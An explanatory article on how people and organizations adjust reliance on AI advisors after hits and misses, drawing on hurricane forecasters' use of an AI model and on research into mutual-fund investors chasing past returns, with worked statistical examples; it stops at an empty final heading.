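# How users and organizations calibrate reliance on AI advisors from recent track records

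## What a track record can tell about the next answer

People take advice from artificial intelligence (AI) systems on medical scans, tax questions, computer code, investments and the weather, and they often learn later whether some of that advice was right. The outputs whose results are known make up the system's track record. Most people who have such a record rely on the system more after it does well and less after it does badly. Mutual fund investors have a reputation for doing this to excess, buying funds that have just done well and selling funds that have just done badly, which economists call performance chasing. Whether users of AI advice do the same, and whether it harms them, depends first on how well recent results predict the next one.

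Philippe Papin, a forecaster at the US National Hurricane Center in Miami, faced such a decision in October 2025, when Tropical Storm Melissa was drifting through the Caribbean. One of his tools was an experimental AI model from Google DeepMind that had been in real-time evaluation only since June. On Hurricane Erin in August, the model had the lowest errors for both path and strength over the first three days, according to Local 10's *New AI forecast model shines during Hurricane Erin* (2025), but it missed the timing of the storm's turn out to sea.

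On 23 October Melissa was weak and lopsided, with winds of 40 knots, and its structure made quick strengthening seem unlikely. Yet all 50 runs of the DeepMind model predicted a major hurricane. In the National Hurricane Center's *Tropical Storm Melissa Discussion Number 10* (2025), Papin followed the models and forecast a Category 4 storm, although the DeepMind model's average track had swung that day from one side of the range of forecasts to the other. Two days later, about 40 of the 50 runs reached Category 5, the top of the scale. In the National Hurricane Center's *Tropical Storm Melissa Discussion Number 17* (2025), Papin gave credence to the AI models on the storm's path because they had been the season's best so far, but kept the forecast strength at the upper end of Category 4, citing the uncertain track.

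Melissa struck Jamaica on 28 October as a Category 5 hurricane. In hindsight, Papin would have done better to follow the model completely, but one storm is weak evidence for doing so as a policy. In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, Hogsett, the center's science operations officer, says the center does not like to judge a model's value by a single success or failure. How much should a few hits and misses change how far a person relies on an advisor?

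### Trust, reliance and calibration

Trust is an attitude toward an advisor, while reliance is the behavior of acting on the advisor's output. A clerk may distrust a scheduling system but have to use it anyway, and an enthusiast may think highly of a chatbot but still check every answer. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) similarly defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party and reliance as acting on that party's advice. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments and argued that measures of trust do not show whether people rely on an AI well.

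*Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) traces the idea that trust can have a right level to research on operators of industrial automation. In that research, trust is calibrated if the system's actual trustworthiness causes it. Researchers have tended to measure both calibrated trust and appropriate reliance by counting how often people follow the machine, so much of the evidence presented as being about trust is about reliance.

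Most of the experiments define good reliance by results. A person over-relies by accepting advice that turns out wrong, and under-relies by rejecting advice that turns out right. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) applied these definitions to teams answering quiz questions with two AI helpers. The teams failed to use correct advice on 3.9% of the occasions when it could have helped them, and they followed the AI to a wrong answer on 1.7% of the occasions when they had started with the right one. These percentages have different denominators, so they don't show which mistake was more common.

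Zero cases of over-reliance or under-reliance is an odd target for someone who cannot see the answer beforehand. Suppose a person and an AI disagree on 100 yes-or-no questions, and the AI is right on 80 of them. If the person has no way to tell which questions the AI will get wrong, the best policy is to follow it every time, which gives 80 right answers. Judged by results, this policy produces 20 cases of over-reliance and none of under-reliance, so a reader might conclude that the person should have followed the AI less. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) found this contradiction in published work. Human-AI teams did worse than the AI alone, which suggests too little reliance, but under the researchers' own definitions the problem was over-reliance.

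To fix this, they judge the decision by what the person could know when making it. They define the level of reliance as the share of disagreements in which the person goes with the AI. They exclude cases of agreement because nobody can tell whether the person was following the AI or their own judgment. The appropriate level is the share that an ideal decision-maker with the same information would choose. Anything above that is over-reliance, and anything below it is under-reliance.

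On this approach, calibrated reliance means relying on the AI when, and only when, it is more likely to be right than the alternative. Over-reliance is following advice that is worse than the alternative, and under-reliance is rejecting advice that is better. "Better" and "worse" refer to the odds beforehand, so Papin's caution about Category 5 does not count as under-reliance just because the storm reached it.

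Guo and colleagues also divide the loss from poor reliance into two parts. One part comes from following the AI too often or too seldom overall. The other, which they call discrimination loss, comes from following it on the wrong occasions. An overall track record helps mainly with the first part, because it shows how often the AI has been right but not which answers are wrong.

### When following the advice pays

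The simplest rule is to follow the AI when it is more likely than the user to be right, so the decision depends on the user's accuracy as well as the AI's. A system that is right 80% of the time is a good advisor to someone who is right 60% of the time, but a bad one to someone who is right 95% of the time.

Work and mistakes also cost something, and the costs move the line. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model a worker who can do a task by hand, hand it to an AI and accept the output, or hand it over and check the output. Let p_w be the worker's chance of success, p_a the AI's, V the difference in value between success and failure, and C the effort of doing the task by hand, with the AI's own running cost set at zero. Leaving out a constant common to all the options, doing the task by hand is worth V × p_w − C and accepting the AI's output is worth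 V × p_a. Unchecked delegation therefore beats manual work when

p_a > p_w − C / V

In the paper's example, the worker is right 75% of the time, the AI is right 65% of the time, and V is 14. For a worker of medium speed, C is 2.5 and the threshold is 57%. This worker therefore gains by handing the task to the AI, even though it is ten percentage points less accurate, because the saved effort outweighs the extra errors.

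Checking an AI's answer is worthwhile when the expected gain from catching errors exceeds the effort of checking. If a check catches an AI error with probability φ, and the worker then redoes the task, the gain from checking is (1 − p_a) × φ × (V × p_w − C). With the same numbers, a check that caught every error would be worth 2.8 for an AI that is right 65% of the time and only 0.4 for one that is right 95% of the time. A good record is therefore a sound reason to check less, which also means that users of a good system will tend to see fewer of its mistakes.

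An employer may disagree with a worker about when to rely on the AI without checking it. In the paper's example, the employer loses more from a failure than the worker does and bears less of the burden of the worker's effort. A worker who is poor at spotting errors, but has no bias or mistaken belief about the AI, then raises their own payoff from 2.0 to 3.1 by delegating without checks, while the value to the employer falls from 6.75 to 4.9.

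In this model, the worker's payoff is linear in the share of tasks delegated, so the best choice is to delegate either everything or nothing. A small change in the AI's estimated accuracy should therefore switch the worker from one to the other when the estimate is near the threshold, but even a large change should have no effect when it is far away. Someone who stops using an AI after one error has not necessarily overreacted, because they may have been nearly indifferent before it.

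When each answer comes with an easily obtained sign of its quality, such as a confidence score, users can follow a finer rule. Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026) prove in *When to Trust the Cheap Check* that the best policy is then to accept answers with scores above one cut-off, reject those below a lower one, and properly check the rest. Suppose a check incurs a loss of 1 unit, acting on a wrong answer a loss of 10, and throwing away a right answer a loss of 5. Accepting has the lowest expected loss when the answer is more than 90% likely to be right, rejecting does when it is less than 20% likely, and checking does in between.

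The proof assumes a calibrated score, meaning that answers with a score of 0.7 are right 70% of the time. But calibration alone does not make a score useful. Kiyani and colleagues point out that if a score always equals the system's average accuracy, it is perfectly calibrated but cannot distinguish one answer from another. A track record reduced to one percentage has the same defect.

Users can judge an AI advisor's next answer somewhat better if they keep a separate track record for each kind of question. According to Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026), the European weather center's AI model predicted storm paths better than the center's conventional model during the 2025 hurricane season, but showed no skill in predicting storm strength. A forecaster who trusted its strength predictions because of its record on paths would have been badly misled.

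### How much one result should change the estimate

Experiments on AI advice commonly compare people with a simple statistical benchmark, the Beta-Bernoulli model. It treats each answer as right or wrong with a fixed but unknown probability, and it represents a person's starting opinion as a tally of imagined earlier answers. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *The Belief Update Gate*, use it in this form:

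new estimate = (S × prior + successes) / (S + trials)

The prior is the accuracy a person expects before seeing any results. S is the strength of that expectation, measured in imagined trials.

Take a person who expects an AI to be right 80% of the time and holds that view with a strength of 10, as if the person had already seen eight right answers and two wrong ones. After one miss the estimate is 8/11, or 0.73. Three straight misses bring it to 8/13, or 0.62. A weaker or stronger prior changes the picture a great deal:

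| Strength of the prior (S) | After one miss | After three straight misses | After nine right out of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.88 |
| 10 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.85 |
| 100 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.81 |

Two people can thus see the same error, react very differently, and both be reasoning correctly. To call a reaction excessive, a researcher needs to know how firm the person's opinion was to begin with. In an earlier paper, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, got at this by asking participants in advance what they would believe if the AI's next answer were right, and what they would believe if it were wrong. Under the formula the gap between the two replies equals 1/(S + 1). A person who starts at 80% and names 82% and 73% has a strength of about 10. One who names 90% and 40% has a strength of 1, and should swing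 wildly for the first few answers. (Measured against this benchmark, the participants moved in the right direction but only about half as far.)

When the estimate of an advisor's accuracy is above 0.5, a wrong answer should move it more than a right one, because each step is proportional to the gap between the result (1 for right, 0 for wrong) and the current estimate. Starting from 0.8 with a strength of 10, a right answer raises the estimate by 1.8 points and a wrong one lowers it by 7.3 points, four times as much. An error by an advisor with a good reputation is more surprising than a success, so a user who reacts more strongly to an AI's failures than to its successes is not necessarily being unfair.

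The order of the results, by contrast, should make no difference as long as the AI's accuracy stays the same. The estimate is 15/20, or 0.75, whether the seven hits come before or after the three misses. A user whose confidence has collapsed by the end of the first sequence but recovered by the end of the second is giving the latest results more weight than the benchmark gives them.

A firm prior can be justified. Before the 2025 season, the National Hurricane Center had tested the DeepMind model on storms from 2022 to 2024, and Local 10 noted that the model's good forecasts for Erin matched those tests. Papin therefore had more to go on than two imagined trials. People who open a new chatbot usually have no comparable evidence, so they base their expectations on its reputation, its advertising, or how it did at some other task.

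### How little ten answers show

Ten results are too few to estimate an AI's accuracy precisely, even though they feel like a fair trial. If an AI gets nine out of ten right, a standard 95% interval for its true accuracy (by Wilson's method) runs from about 60% to 98%. A user might reasonably stop checking an AI that is right 98% of the time, but many users would do better alone if the figure were 60%.

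A single error is equally weak evidence about a system's accuracy. A system with a true accuracy of 90% will make at least one mistake in ten answers 65% of the time. Even a streak of errors is weak evidence of a decline if the record is long. Over 430 answers, the same system has roughly a one-in-three chance of making three errors in a row at some point. Someone using it during such a streak will find it hard to believe that its accuracy hasn't changed.

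Telling two good systems apart takes far more data than most users ever see. Distinguishing 90% accuracy from 95% takes about 430 cases per system, under the usual standards of an 80% chance of detecting the difference and a 5% risk of a false alarm. Giving both systems the same questions reduces the number of cases needed, because neither can benefit from an easier set. If the better system alone is right on 7% of the questions and the worse one alone on 2%, about 280 shared questions are enough.

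Short records are even more misleading when a user picks the best of several. A system that is right 70% of the time will score nine or better out of ten about 15% of the time. If ten such systems answer ten questions each, there is about an 80% chance that at least one of them scores nine or ten. A user who adopts the top scorer will expect 90% accuracy but get 70%.

Laboratory experiments can hide how much a short track record varies by chance. Biswas and colleagues showed participants ten answers per task and fixed the AI's accuracy at 30%, 60% or 90% depending on the task, so a 90% system always made exactly one error. This is a sensible way to control what participants see, but outside the laboratory a 90% system gets exactly nine out of ten answers right only 39% of the time. Users there have to judge a system from records that mostly overstate or understate its accuracy slightly.

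All of these figures assume independent cases, but real cases are often related. The National Hurricane Center issues forecasts every six hours, so its 240 official Atlantic forecasts in 2025 covered just 13 storms. A model that gets the steering winds wrong for one storm may repeat the same error a dozen times. Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report*, found that the DeepMind model's track forecasts were slightly better than the official ones from 12 to 72 hours ahead. Their comparison excludes the first two storms, when the model was not yet available. Melissa was the thirteenth storm, so the record that Papin relied on in October came from ten earlier storms. Similarly, a programmer who sees an AI fail five times on one awkward codebase has evidence from only that codebase.

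A track record also reflects the difficulty of the cases as well as the skill of the advisor. The center adjusts for this by comparing every forecast with that of a deliberately simple model, which uses only climatology and the storm's current motion. From 1990 to 2009, the simple model's errors accounted for 67% of the year-to-year variation in the center's track errors for one-day forecasts and 23% for five-day forecasts. Much of the difference between good and bad years, at least for short-range forecasts, therefore came from how hard the storms were to predict. Cangialosi and colleagues warn that the correction is probably less useful for small samples such as a single storm. Ordinary users of AI advice have no such baseline, so when an assistant makes two mistakes in a morning, they cannot readily tell whether it is worse than they thought or the questions were harder than usual.

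### When recent results deserve more weight

The case for ignoring the order of past results depends on the advisor's accuracy being fixed. An AI advisor's accuracy often changes because developers replace the model behind the product, sometimes without users noticing. Hogsett lists the speed at which AI systems evolve among their drawbacks for forecasters. If a different system answered last year's questions, those results only partly reflect the current system's accuracy, and counting them in full would be a mistake.

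A common way to give recent results more weight than old ones is a forgetting factor. After each new answer, the user multiplies the weight of all earlier results by a number slightly below one. With a factor of 0.9, the latest result has a weight of 1, the one before it 0.9, and the one before that 0.81. Over a long history the weights add up to about 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, so the estimate rests on the equivalent of about ten results, however many more accumulate. With a factor of 0.99, it rests on the equivalent of about a hundred.

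Suppose an AI has been right 80% of the time over 100 answers, and then gets the next ten right. Weighting all 110 answers equally puts its accuracy at 82%, while a forgetting factor of 0.9 puts it at 93%. If an update has raised the AI's accuracy to 95%, the 93% estimate is much closer, and the equal-weight average would need hundreds more answers to catch up. If nothing has changed, the 93% estimate is too high, and acting on it is performance chasing.

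An estimate that adjusts quickly to change stays noisy, however many answers come in. If a system's accuracy stays at 80%, an estimate with a forgetting factor of 0.9 keeps varying around that value with a standard deviation of about 9 points, compared with about 3 points at a factor of 0.99. The right factor depends on how often the advisor really changes, which users seldom know. A user who learns the date of an update can do better than steady forgetting by keeping the old estimate as a starting point and cutting its strength, for example from 100 imagined trials to 10. The next few answers then count for a lot, and each further answer counts for less as the new record grows.

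Hurricane forecasters use a corrected consensus, called HCCA, that weights several models by their past performance and tries to remove their known biases. Cangialosi and colleagues report that in 2025 it gave the best track forecasts of the main consensus methods at every range. Weighting advisors by past performance can be reasonable when the weights come from a large body of comparable cases.

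### When following the record becomes a mistake

The updating formula can also be written as a weighted average of the prior and the observed success rate, where the observed rate gets a weight of n/(S + n), S is the prior strength and n is the number of results. With a prior strength of 10 and ten results, the record deserves half the weight. A person who gives it more weight than the formula does is chasing performance. This is likely to happen or do harm when samples are small, people overreact or performance has low persistence.

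The most common mistake is reading too much into a small sample. After two results, the track record should get a weight of only one sixth, but two results are enough for people to form an impression, and that impression feels as vivid as one based on many more.

People can overreact to a track record of any length by changing their estimate of an AI's accuracy more than the results justify, given the strength of their prior. For example, someone might lower their estimate from 80% to 50% after one miss, when their earlier opinion was firm enough to warrant a drop only to 73%. Overreaction does not always change the person's decision. If they would do better with the AI at any accuracy above 57%, they will still use it after lowering their estimate too far, from 80% to 65%. If they lower it to 50%, they will give up a useful advisor.

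Persistence is the degree to which past performance predicts future performance. When it is low, even a long record interpreted cautiously is a poor guide. An AI model should have high persistence if its developer leaves it unchanged and it keeps receiving the same kind of question, because the same software is doing the same task. The hurricane evidence supports this, though it covers only two seasons. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports that through 6 September 2026 the DeepMind model was about as accurate as the official forecasts of storm strength, and the corrected consensus was more accurate than both. A mutual fund's past returns, by contrast, are a poor predictor of its later ones. Increasing reliance after a good year can therefore be reasonable with an AI model but a mistake with a fund.

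## How fund investors follow past returns

A mutual fund pools its investors' money and buys shares or bonds with it. Most funds let people add or withdraw money at the current value of the fund's holdings, so demand for a fund raises its size rather than its price. Funds publish their size and returns, so economists can measure how strongly investors respond to a track record. They call this response the flow-performance relation, meaning the link between a fund's past return and the money that later enters or leaves it.

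### Measuring the response

A fund's assets also grow when its investments gain value, so researchers have to subtract that growth to find the new money. Sirri and Tufano (1998), in *Costly Search and Mutual Fund Flows*, used a formula that later work adopted widely. With A_t for the fund's assets at the end of year t and R_t for its return during that year, it is

flow_t = (A_t − A_(t−1) × (1 + R_t)) / A_(t−1)

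A fund that starts the year with $100 million and earns 10% would reach $110 million on its own. If it ends the year with $125 million, investors have added $15 million, and the flow is 15%.

Sirri and Tufano applied this to 690 US stock funds between 1971 and 1990. Each year they ranked every fund from 0 (worst) to 1 (best) among funds with the same objective and regressed the next year's flow on that rank. They controlled for the fund's size, fees and volatility and for the flow into its whole category, and they let the slope differ in each fifth of the ranking. In the top fifth the slope was 1.693, so moving from the 80th percentile to the top was associated with about 34 percentage points more flow. Moving from the 20th percentile to the 80th, three times as far, was associated with only about 9 points more. In the bottom fifth the slope was close to zero, so the worst fund in a category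 had about the same flow as one at the 20th percentile.

Investors responded most to the latest year's returns. When Sirri and Tufano entered each of the past three years separately in their regression, the slope of fund inflows on performance among top performers was 1.03 for the most recent year, compared with 0.31 and 0.40 for the two years before it.

Economists call a line convex if it gets steeper as it rises. Sirri and Tufano note that Ippolito found a similar pattern in 1992 in 143 funds, whose growth responded more to returns above the market benchmark than to returns below it. Chevalier and Ellison (1997), in *Risk Taking by Mutual Funds as a Response to Incentives*, estimated the relation for growth funds and growth-and-income funds from 1982 to 1992. They worried that it can encourage fund companies to gamble, because the companies earn fees on their assets and a very good year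 can bring in far more money than a very bad year drives out. They found that funds did change their risk toward the end of the year in line with this incentive. This behavior may have faded. According to *Changes in Mutual Fund Flows and Managerial Incentives*, poor performers took more risk toward the end of each year before 2000, but not in later years.

### Do losing funds really keep their money?

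The flat stretch at the bottom could be an artifact of databases that drop closed funds, because the funds that lost everything would be missing. Sirri and Tufano had records of closed funds for 1987 to 1990. They counted each closure as a 100% outflow and still found only a weak response among the worst performers.

Net flows, however, can hide how much money moves in each direction. A fund that takes in $70,000 and pays out $20,000 has the same net flow as one that takes in $170,000 and pays out $120,000. Yadav and Covachev, in *On the relation between flows and performance in the mutual fund industry*, separated purchases from redemptions using funds' regulatory filings for 2000 to 2013. In an average month, investors bought shares worth 3.28% of fund assets and redeemed shares worth 2.81%, so the net flow was much smaller than either. Redemptions responded most strongly to performance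 in the bottom third of funds. Net flows were therefore more sensitive to performance among the worst and best funds than among those in the middle, and this pattern held in all 14 years.

This contradicts the idea that investors ignore bad results, but less completely than it seems to, because Yadav and Covachev fitted one slope to the whole bottom third of funds. Their estimate cannot show whether the response disappears among the very worst funds, where Sirri and Tufano found no response.

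Spiegel and Zhang raised a more radical objection in 2013, arguing that the curve is an artifact of dividing flows by assets. In their account, flows rise linearly with past returns, steeply for young, small funds and gently for other funds, and pooling the two groups produces the curve. When they measured each fund's change in market share instead, the relation was linear. Yadav and Covachev repeated the market-share test and found a curve. They also show that a fund's change in market share is a linear function of its percentage flow, and conclude that the two methods must agree. That conclusion is too strong, because the multiplier depends on the fund's size, so the market-share method gives large funds more weight. Their separate regressions for young, small funds and for other funds are better evidence against the pooling explanation, because the curve appears in both groups.

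*Investor reaction to Mutual fund performance* (Keswani and Stolin, 2012) used British data to track fund purchases and sales through seven channels from 1992 to 2001. The curve in the relationship between past returns and fund flows came from purchases by retail investors, not from withdrawals. Among retail investors, clients of independent financial advisors bought winners and sold losers most strongly, while clients of agents tied to one fund company did neither. Independent advisors got about 90% of their income from commissions, and they earned a new commission when a client moved to another company's fund. Some of the apparent response to past returns may therefore reflect advisors' interest in earning commissions rather than investors' faith in those returns.

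In *Return Persistence and Fund Flows in the Worst Performing Mutual Funds*, Berk and Tonks (2007) point out another reason for purchases and withdrawals to differ. Anyone can put money into a winning fund, but only current investors can take money out of a losing one.

Franzoni and Schmalz (2013), in *Fund Flows in Rational Markets*, found that flows were more than twice as sensitive to a fund's rank in downturns as in upturns (slopes of 0.045 and 0.020). They argue that this is sensible because investors do not know exactly how much market risk each fund takes, and a booming market magnifies that uncertainty. A fund's lead over its rivals is therefore weaker evidence of skill in a boom than in a slump.

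### Why chase winners that do not repeat?

Following past returns needs explaining because there is little evidence that good funds stay good for more than a year. Carhart's 1997 study, the starting point for most later work, compared funds' returns with what they could have earned from the general market, small companies, cheap shares and momentum, the tendency of recently rising shares to keep rising for a while. According to Berk and Tonks, Carhart found no persistence beyond one year after these adjustments, except that the worst funds kept doing badly. Neither fees nor heavy trading could explain this exception. Later researchers found some persistence among good funds over periods shorter than a year, but the trading strategy that seemed to exploit it ignored transaction costs.

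Berk and Green (2004), in *Mutual Fund Flows and Performance in Rational Markets*, turned the puzzle around: performance fails to persist because investors chase it. In their model managers differ in skill, and nobody knows how good a manager is, including the manager. Investors update their estimate after each year's return, much as the Beta-Bernoulli benchmark does for an AI's accuracy. Skill is also harder to apply to a large fund, because large trades move prices against the fund and a manager has only so many good ideas. Money flows in whenever investors expect the fund to beat a passive investment of the same risk, and out whenever they expect it to lag. The movement stops when

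expected skill = running costs per dollar + fee

Suppose investors think a manager can beat the market by 4% a year before costs, and the fee is 1%. The fund grows until its trading costs reach 3%. After an excellent year, investors raise their estimate of the manager's skill to 5%, and new money arrives until trading costs reach 4%. The manager now runs a bigger fund and collects more in fees, but the new investors can expect no more than a passive investment would give them, even though they were right about the manager's skill.

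Berk and Green then gave the model realistic numbers, including a fee of 1.5% and an average skill of 6.5%. By their formula, a fund that beats its benchmark by 10 percentage points in its first year attracts new money worth 53% of its assets. The same result in its twentieth year attracts only 13%, because investors know the manager much better by then. If the fund falls short by 10 points in its first year, investors withdraw 38% of its assets. Flows therefore respond more to a good year than to an equally bad one, as they do in the data. The curve relating flows to returns follows Chevalier and Ellison's estimates for two-year-old funds fairly well, but it has no flat stretch at the bottom like the one Sirri and Tufano found.

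With these numbers, about 80% of managers have enough skill to earn back their fee on at least the first dollar they manage. Berk and Green picked the skill figures by eye to match how long funds survive and how flows respond, so the 80% follows from the model and isn't separate evidence that managers are skilled.

Berk and Tonks tested the idea that investor flows remove persistence in fund performance, using a case it was not built to explain. If the idea is right, performance should persist where money doesn't move. After one bad year the alert investors leave, and those who remain are slower to react. A second bad year should then cause a weaker outflow, and the fund should go on underperforming. Both predictions held in US data from 1962 to 2004, while funds with only one bad year behind them showed no significant persistence. The test supports the claim that flows erode differences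 in performance, but it also depends on some investors staying in bad funds, which the model's fully rational investors would not do.

### Learning about skill, or counting stars

Many investors seem to use a much simpler method than Berk and Green's. The research firm Morningstar rates funds from one to five stars based on past returns, adjusted slightly for risk. In *What Do Mutual Fund Investors Really Care About?*, Ben-David, Li and colleagues (2019) found that five-star funds took in $656 billion between 1997 and 2011. They also picked the same number of top funds by other measures, from plain returns to returns adjusted for four kinds of risk. Those groups took in only $274 billion to $326 billion, and the sophisticated measures predicted where the money went no better than plain returns did.

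| Morningstar rating | 1 star | 2 stars | 3 stars | 4 stars | 5 stars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average monthly flow | −1.54% | −1.23% | −0.69% | +0.17% | +1.14% |

Each extra star increases net flows into a fund by more than the one before it, so the relationship is convex here too. But investors still withdraw heavily from one-star funds, which lose 1.54% of their assets a month, or about 17% a year.

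Barber, Huang and Odean (2016), in *Which factors matter to investors?*, present investors as more discerning. They split each fund's return into the part due to the market, the parts due to other common factors (such as holding small companies or a particular industry) and the remainder, called alpha, the usual measure of skill. A careful investor would reward only alpha. Flows into and out of funds responded much less to returns that came from the market than to alpha, as if investors knew that a fund with high market risk will do well in a boom whoever manages it. But flows responded nearly as much to most of the other factors as to alpha, so investors were crediting the manager when, for example, small companies had a good year. Wealthier investors, and those who bought without a broker, made this mistake less often.

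Ben-David and colleagues tested whether that method could detect naive investors. They simulated flows from investors who chased raw returns and star ratings without allowing for market returns, then ran Barber, Huang and Odean's regression on them. The coefficients were statistically indistinguishable from those from real flows. Investors can appear to discount market returns simply because flows follow performance more closely at some times than at others, a variation that Franzoni and Schmalz measured. The simulation removes the main reason for thinking that investors allow for market risk, though it does not prove that they ignore it.

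A change at Morningstar in June 2002 allowed a cleaner test. The firm switched from ranking all US stock funds together to ranking them against funds of a similar style, and more than half of all funds got a different rating that month. Investors who had their own view of how to adjust for style should have reacted more to one kind of rating than to the other, but flows followed the ratings as closely after the change as before. *Discontinued Positive Feedback Trading and the Decline of Return Predictability* also reports that the new method contributed to a decline in the persistence that Carhart had studied, which implies that investors chasing past returns had caused some of it.

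In the published version of their paper, Ben-David, Li and colleagues (2022) report the same simple chasing among index funds, which copy a market index. An index fund's manager has no stock-picking skill for investors to learn about, so this chasing is hard to reconcile with Berk and Green's explanation. Ling, Ma and Yao, in *Beyond Returns*, found that the shape of a fund's price chart also matters. Of two funds with the same five-year return, the one that fell and then recovered attracts more money than the one that rose early and then fell, although the shape does not predict later returns.

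Even if Berk and Green are wrong about how investors reason, they could be right about the effect, because money that follows stars also makes successful funds bigger and harder to run. But naive investors have no reason to stop at the right point, and they may keep buying until a fund is too large to match a passive investment. Losses from such timing show up in the investor return gap.

### When a failing strategy gets replaced

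Lynch and Musto (2003), in *How Investors Interpret Past Fund Returns*, offer a rational explanation for the flat stretch at the bottom. Fund companies fire managers or drop methods of picking shares after bad results, not good ones. In their model, a fund's return depends on the company's lasting ability, its current strategy, and luck. The strategy's contribution carries over to the next year unless the company replaces the strategy with a new, unknown one.

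If a fund company drops any strategy that trails the market by more than 5%, two funds that trail by 6% and by 20% will both get new strategies, and most of the difference between them will disappear. Investors therefore have little reason to treat them differently. Two funds that lead the market by 6% and by 20% will both keep their strategies, so the gap between them matters much more to investors.

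Lynch and Musto looked for signs of a new strategy in changes of manager and in shifts in the kinds of risk a fund took. Among poor performers, flows depended less on how badly the fund had done if it had changed course, a difference that was statistically significant in five of six tests. The model also implies that past results should predict later ones less well after such a change, but they could confirm this only for changes of manager, which are fairly rare. In an earlier study by Khorana that they cite, 10.5% of funds in the bottom half replaced their manager the following year, compared with 5.3% in the top half. Unless many of the other poor performers quietly changed their methods, replacement can explain only part of the pattern. It also does not explain why anyone stays in the very worst funds, a question Lynch and Musto do not try to answer.

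### Carrying the explanations over to AI

Berk and Green's mechanism mostly fails for AI advice, because a correct answer to a tax question stays correct when a million other people receive it. People who start using an accurate system late benefit as much as the early users did, so a good record remains a reason to choose it. Share tips are an exception, since acting on them moves the price. The mechanism also protects careless fund investors, who lose little by choosing badly if other people's money has already evened out the prospects of all funds. Careless AI users have no such protection, because an inaccurate system does not improve when others leave, and those who stay bear the full effect of its errors.

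Individual users' reliance on an AI advisor should not be expected to follow the convex shape either. That shape describes the total money flowing into and out of a fund, and it arises partly because anyone can buy but only current investors can sell. The number of people using an AI product might follow such a curve, but a person deciding whether to accept the next answer can reduce their reliance as easily as increase it.

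Ben-David and colleagues' explanation applies more easily to AI advisors, because it depends on people's limited time and knowledge rather than on how fund returns arise. It suggests that users will follow public rankings of AI systems without checking the method behind them, and will keep following them after the method changes. Following rankings could help AI users more than it helps fund investors, since an AI's accuracy tends to persist more than a fund's returns, but only if the tests behind the ranking resemble the users' own questions.

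Lynch and Musto's argument applies when a developer withdraws a version that has done badly. A user who knows the faulty version is gone has little reason to care how bad it was. But developers also replace versions that worked well, whereas fund companies tend to keep strategies that have done well. Fund investors can also often guess after a very bad year that the company will change its strategy, but users can't infer from a few wrong answers that a new version of an AI is coming.

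## What chasing past returns costs

The usual evidence that fund investors lose money by chasing past returns is the investor return gap, which is a fund's reported return minus the return earned by the average dollar invested in it. Recent research suggests that bad timing costs investors as a group much less than the best-known estimate of this gap, which Morningstar publishes every year. Most of the estimated gap appears to come from the way Morningstar calculates it.

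### Two ways to measure a return

A fund reports its time-weighted return, which is what an investor would have earned by putting in one sum at the start and leaving it alone. With R_t for the fund's return in period t and T for the number of periods, it is

time-weighted return = ((1 + R_1) × (1 + R_2) × … × (1 + R_T))^(1/T) − 1

The dollar-weighted return also depends on when investors added and withdrew money. It is an internal rate of return, meaning the one constant rate at which the starting balance and all later deposits and withdrawals would have produced the final balance. Padmanabhan, Panis and Tardiff (2017), in *The Ability of Investors to Time Purchases and Sales of Mutual Funds*, define it as the rate d that solves

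A_0 × (1 + d)^T + F_1 × (1 + d)^(T−1) + … + F_T = A_T

A_0 and A_T are the fund's assets at the start and end, and F_t is the net amount investors add at the end of period t, which is negative if they withdraw more than they put in.

Suppose a fund gains 20% in one year and loses 10% in the next. A dollar left in it for both years becomes 1.2 × 0.9 = $1.08, so its time-weighted return is 3.9% a year. An investor puts in $100 at the start, sees the gain and adds $900 after the first year. That makes $1,020 exposed to the loss, and $918 at the end. The dollar-weighted return solves

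100 × (1 + d)² + 900 × (1 + d) = 918

which gives −7.5% a year. The fund made money, the investor lost money, and the investor return gap is 11.4 percentage points.

### Morningstar's estimate

In *Mind the Gap 2026*, Morningstar's latest study, Ptak (2026) pooled the assets and monthly flows of nearly 23,000 US funds that existed at the start of 2016, including those that later closed or merged. The pool includes mutual funds and exchange-traded funds (ETFs), which investors can trade on a stock exchange during the day. Over the ten years to the end of 2025, the average dollar invested in these funds earned 8.7% a year, while the funds themselves earned 9.9%.

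| Type of fund | Average dollar, per year | Funds, per year | Gap (points, from unrounded returns) |
|---|---|---|---|
| US stock | 12.8% | 13.3% | 0.4 |
| Allocation (a mix of assets) | 7.8% | 8.4% | 0.7 |
| Taxable bond | 1.9% | 3.0% | 1.0 |
| International stock | 7.8% | 8.9% | 1.1 |
| Municipal bond | 1.1% | 2.2% | 1.1 |
| Sector stock | 9.4% | 10.6% | 1.2 |
| Alternative strategies | 2.6% | 4.1% | 1.6 |
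| All funds | 8.7% | 9.9% | 1.2 |

The gap was wider for ETFs (1.6 points) than for ordinary mutual funds (1.2), and wider for funds run by stock pickers (1.6) than for index funds (1.1). It varied most with volatility, from 0.4 points in the least volatile fifth of funds to 2.1 in the most volatile fifth. Ptak suspects that big swings tempt investors to trade more often and at worse times.

The gap for all funds together is wider than for five of the seven types, partly because it also reflects money moving between types. Over the decade, investors withdrew a net $1.6 trillion from the study's US stock funds and added $1.5 trillion to its taxable bond funds, while stocks earned far more than bonds. Selling what has risen to buy bonds is the opposite of chasing past returns. Some of these investors may have been rebalancing or preparing for retirement, and some of the money leaving stock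 funds probably went into newer stock funds, which the study leaves out.

Ptak warns against treating the gap as proof that investors behave badly. Putting part of every paycheck into a fund or rebalancing regularly can also open a gap. Ptak adds that gaps may not be costs anyone paid. The same study nevertheless converts the gap into $3.8 trillion of "timing-related effects" over the decade, which Institutional Investor's *Returns Gap Shows Investors Can't Stop Chasing Performance* reported as the cost of poorly timed trades.

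### The hindsight effect

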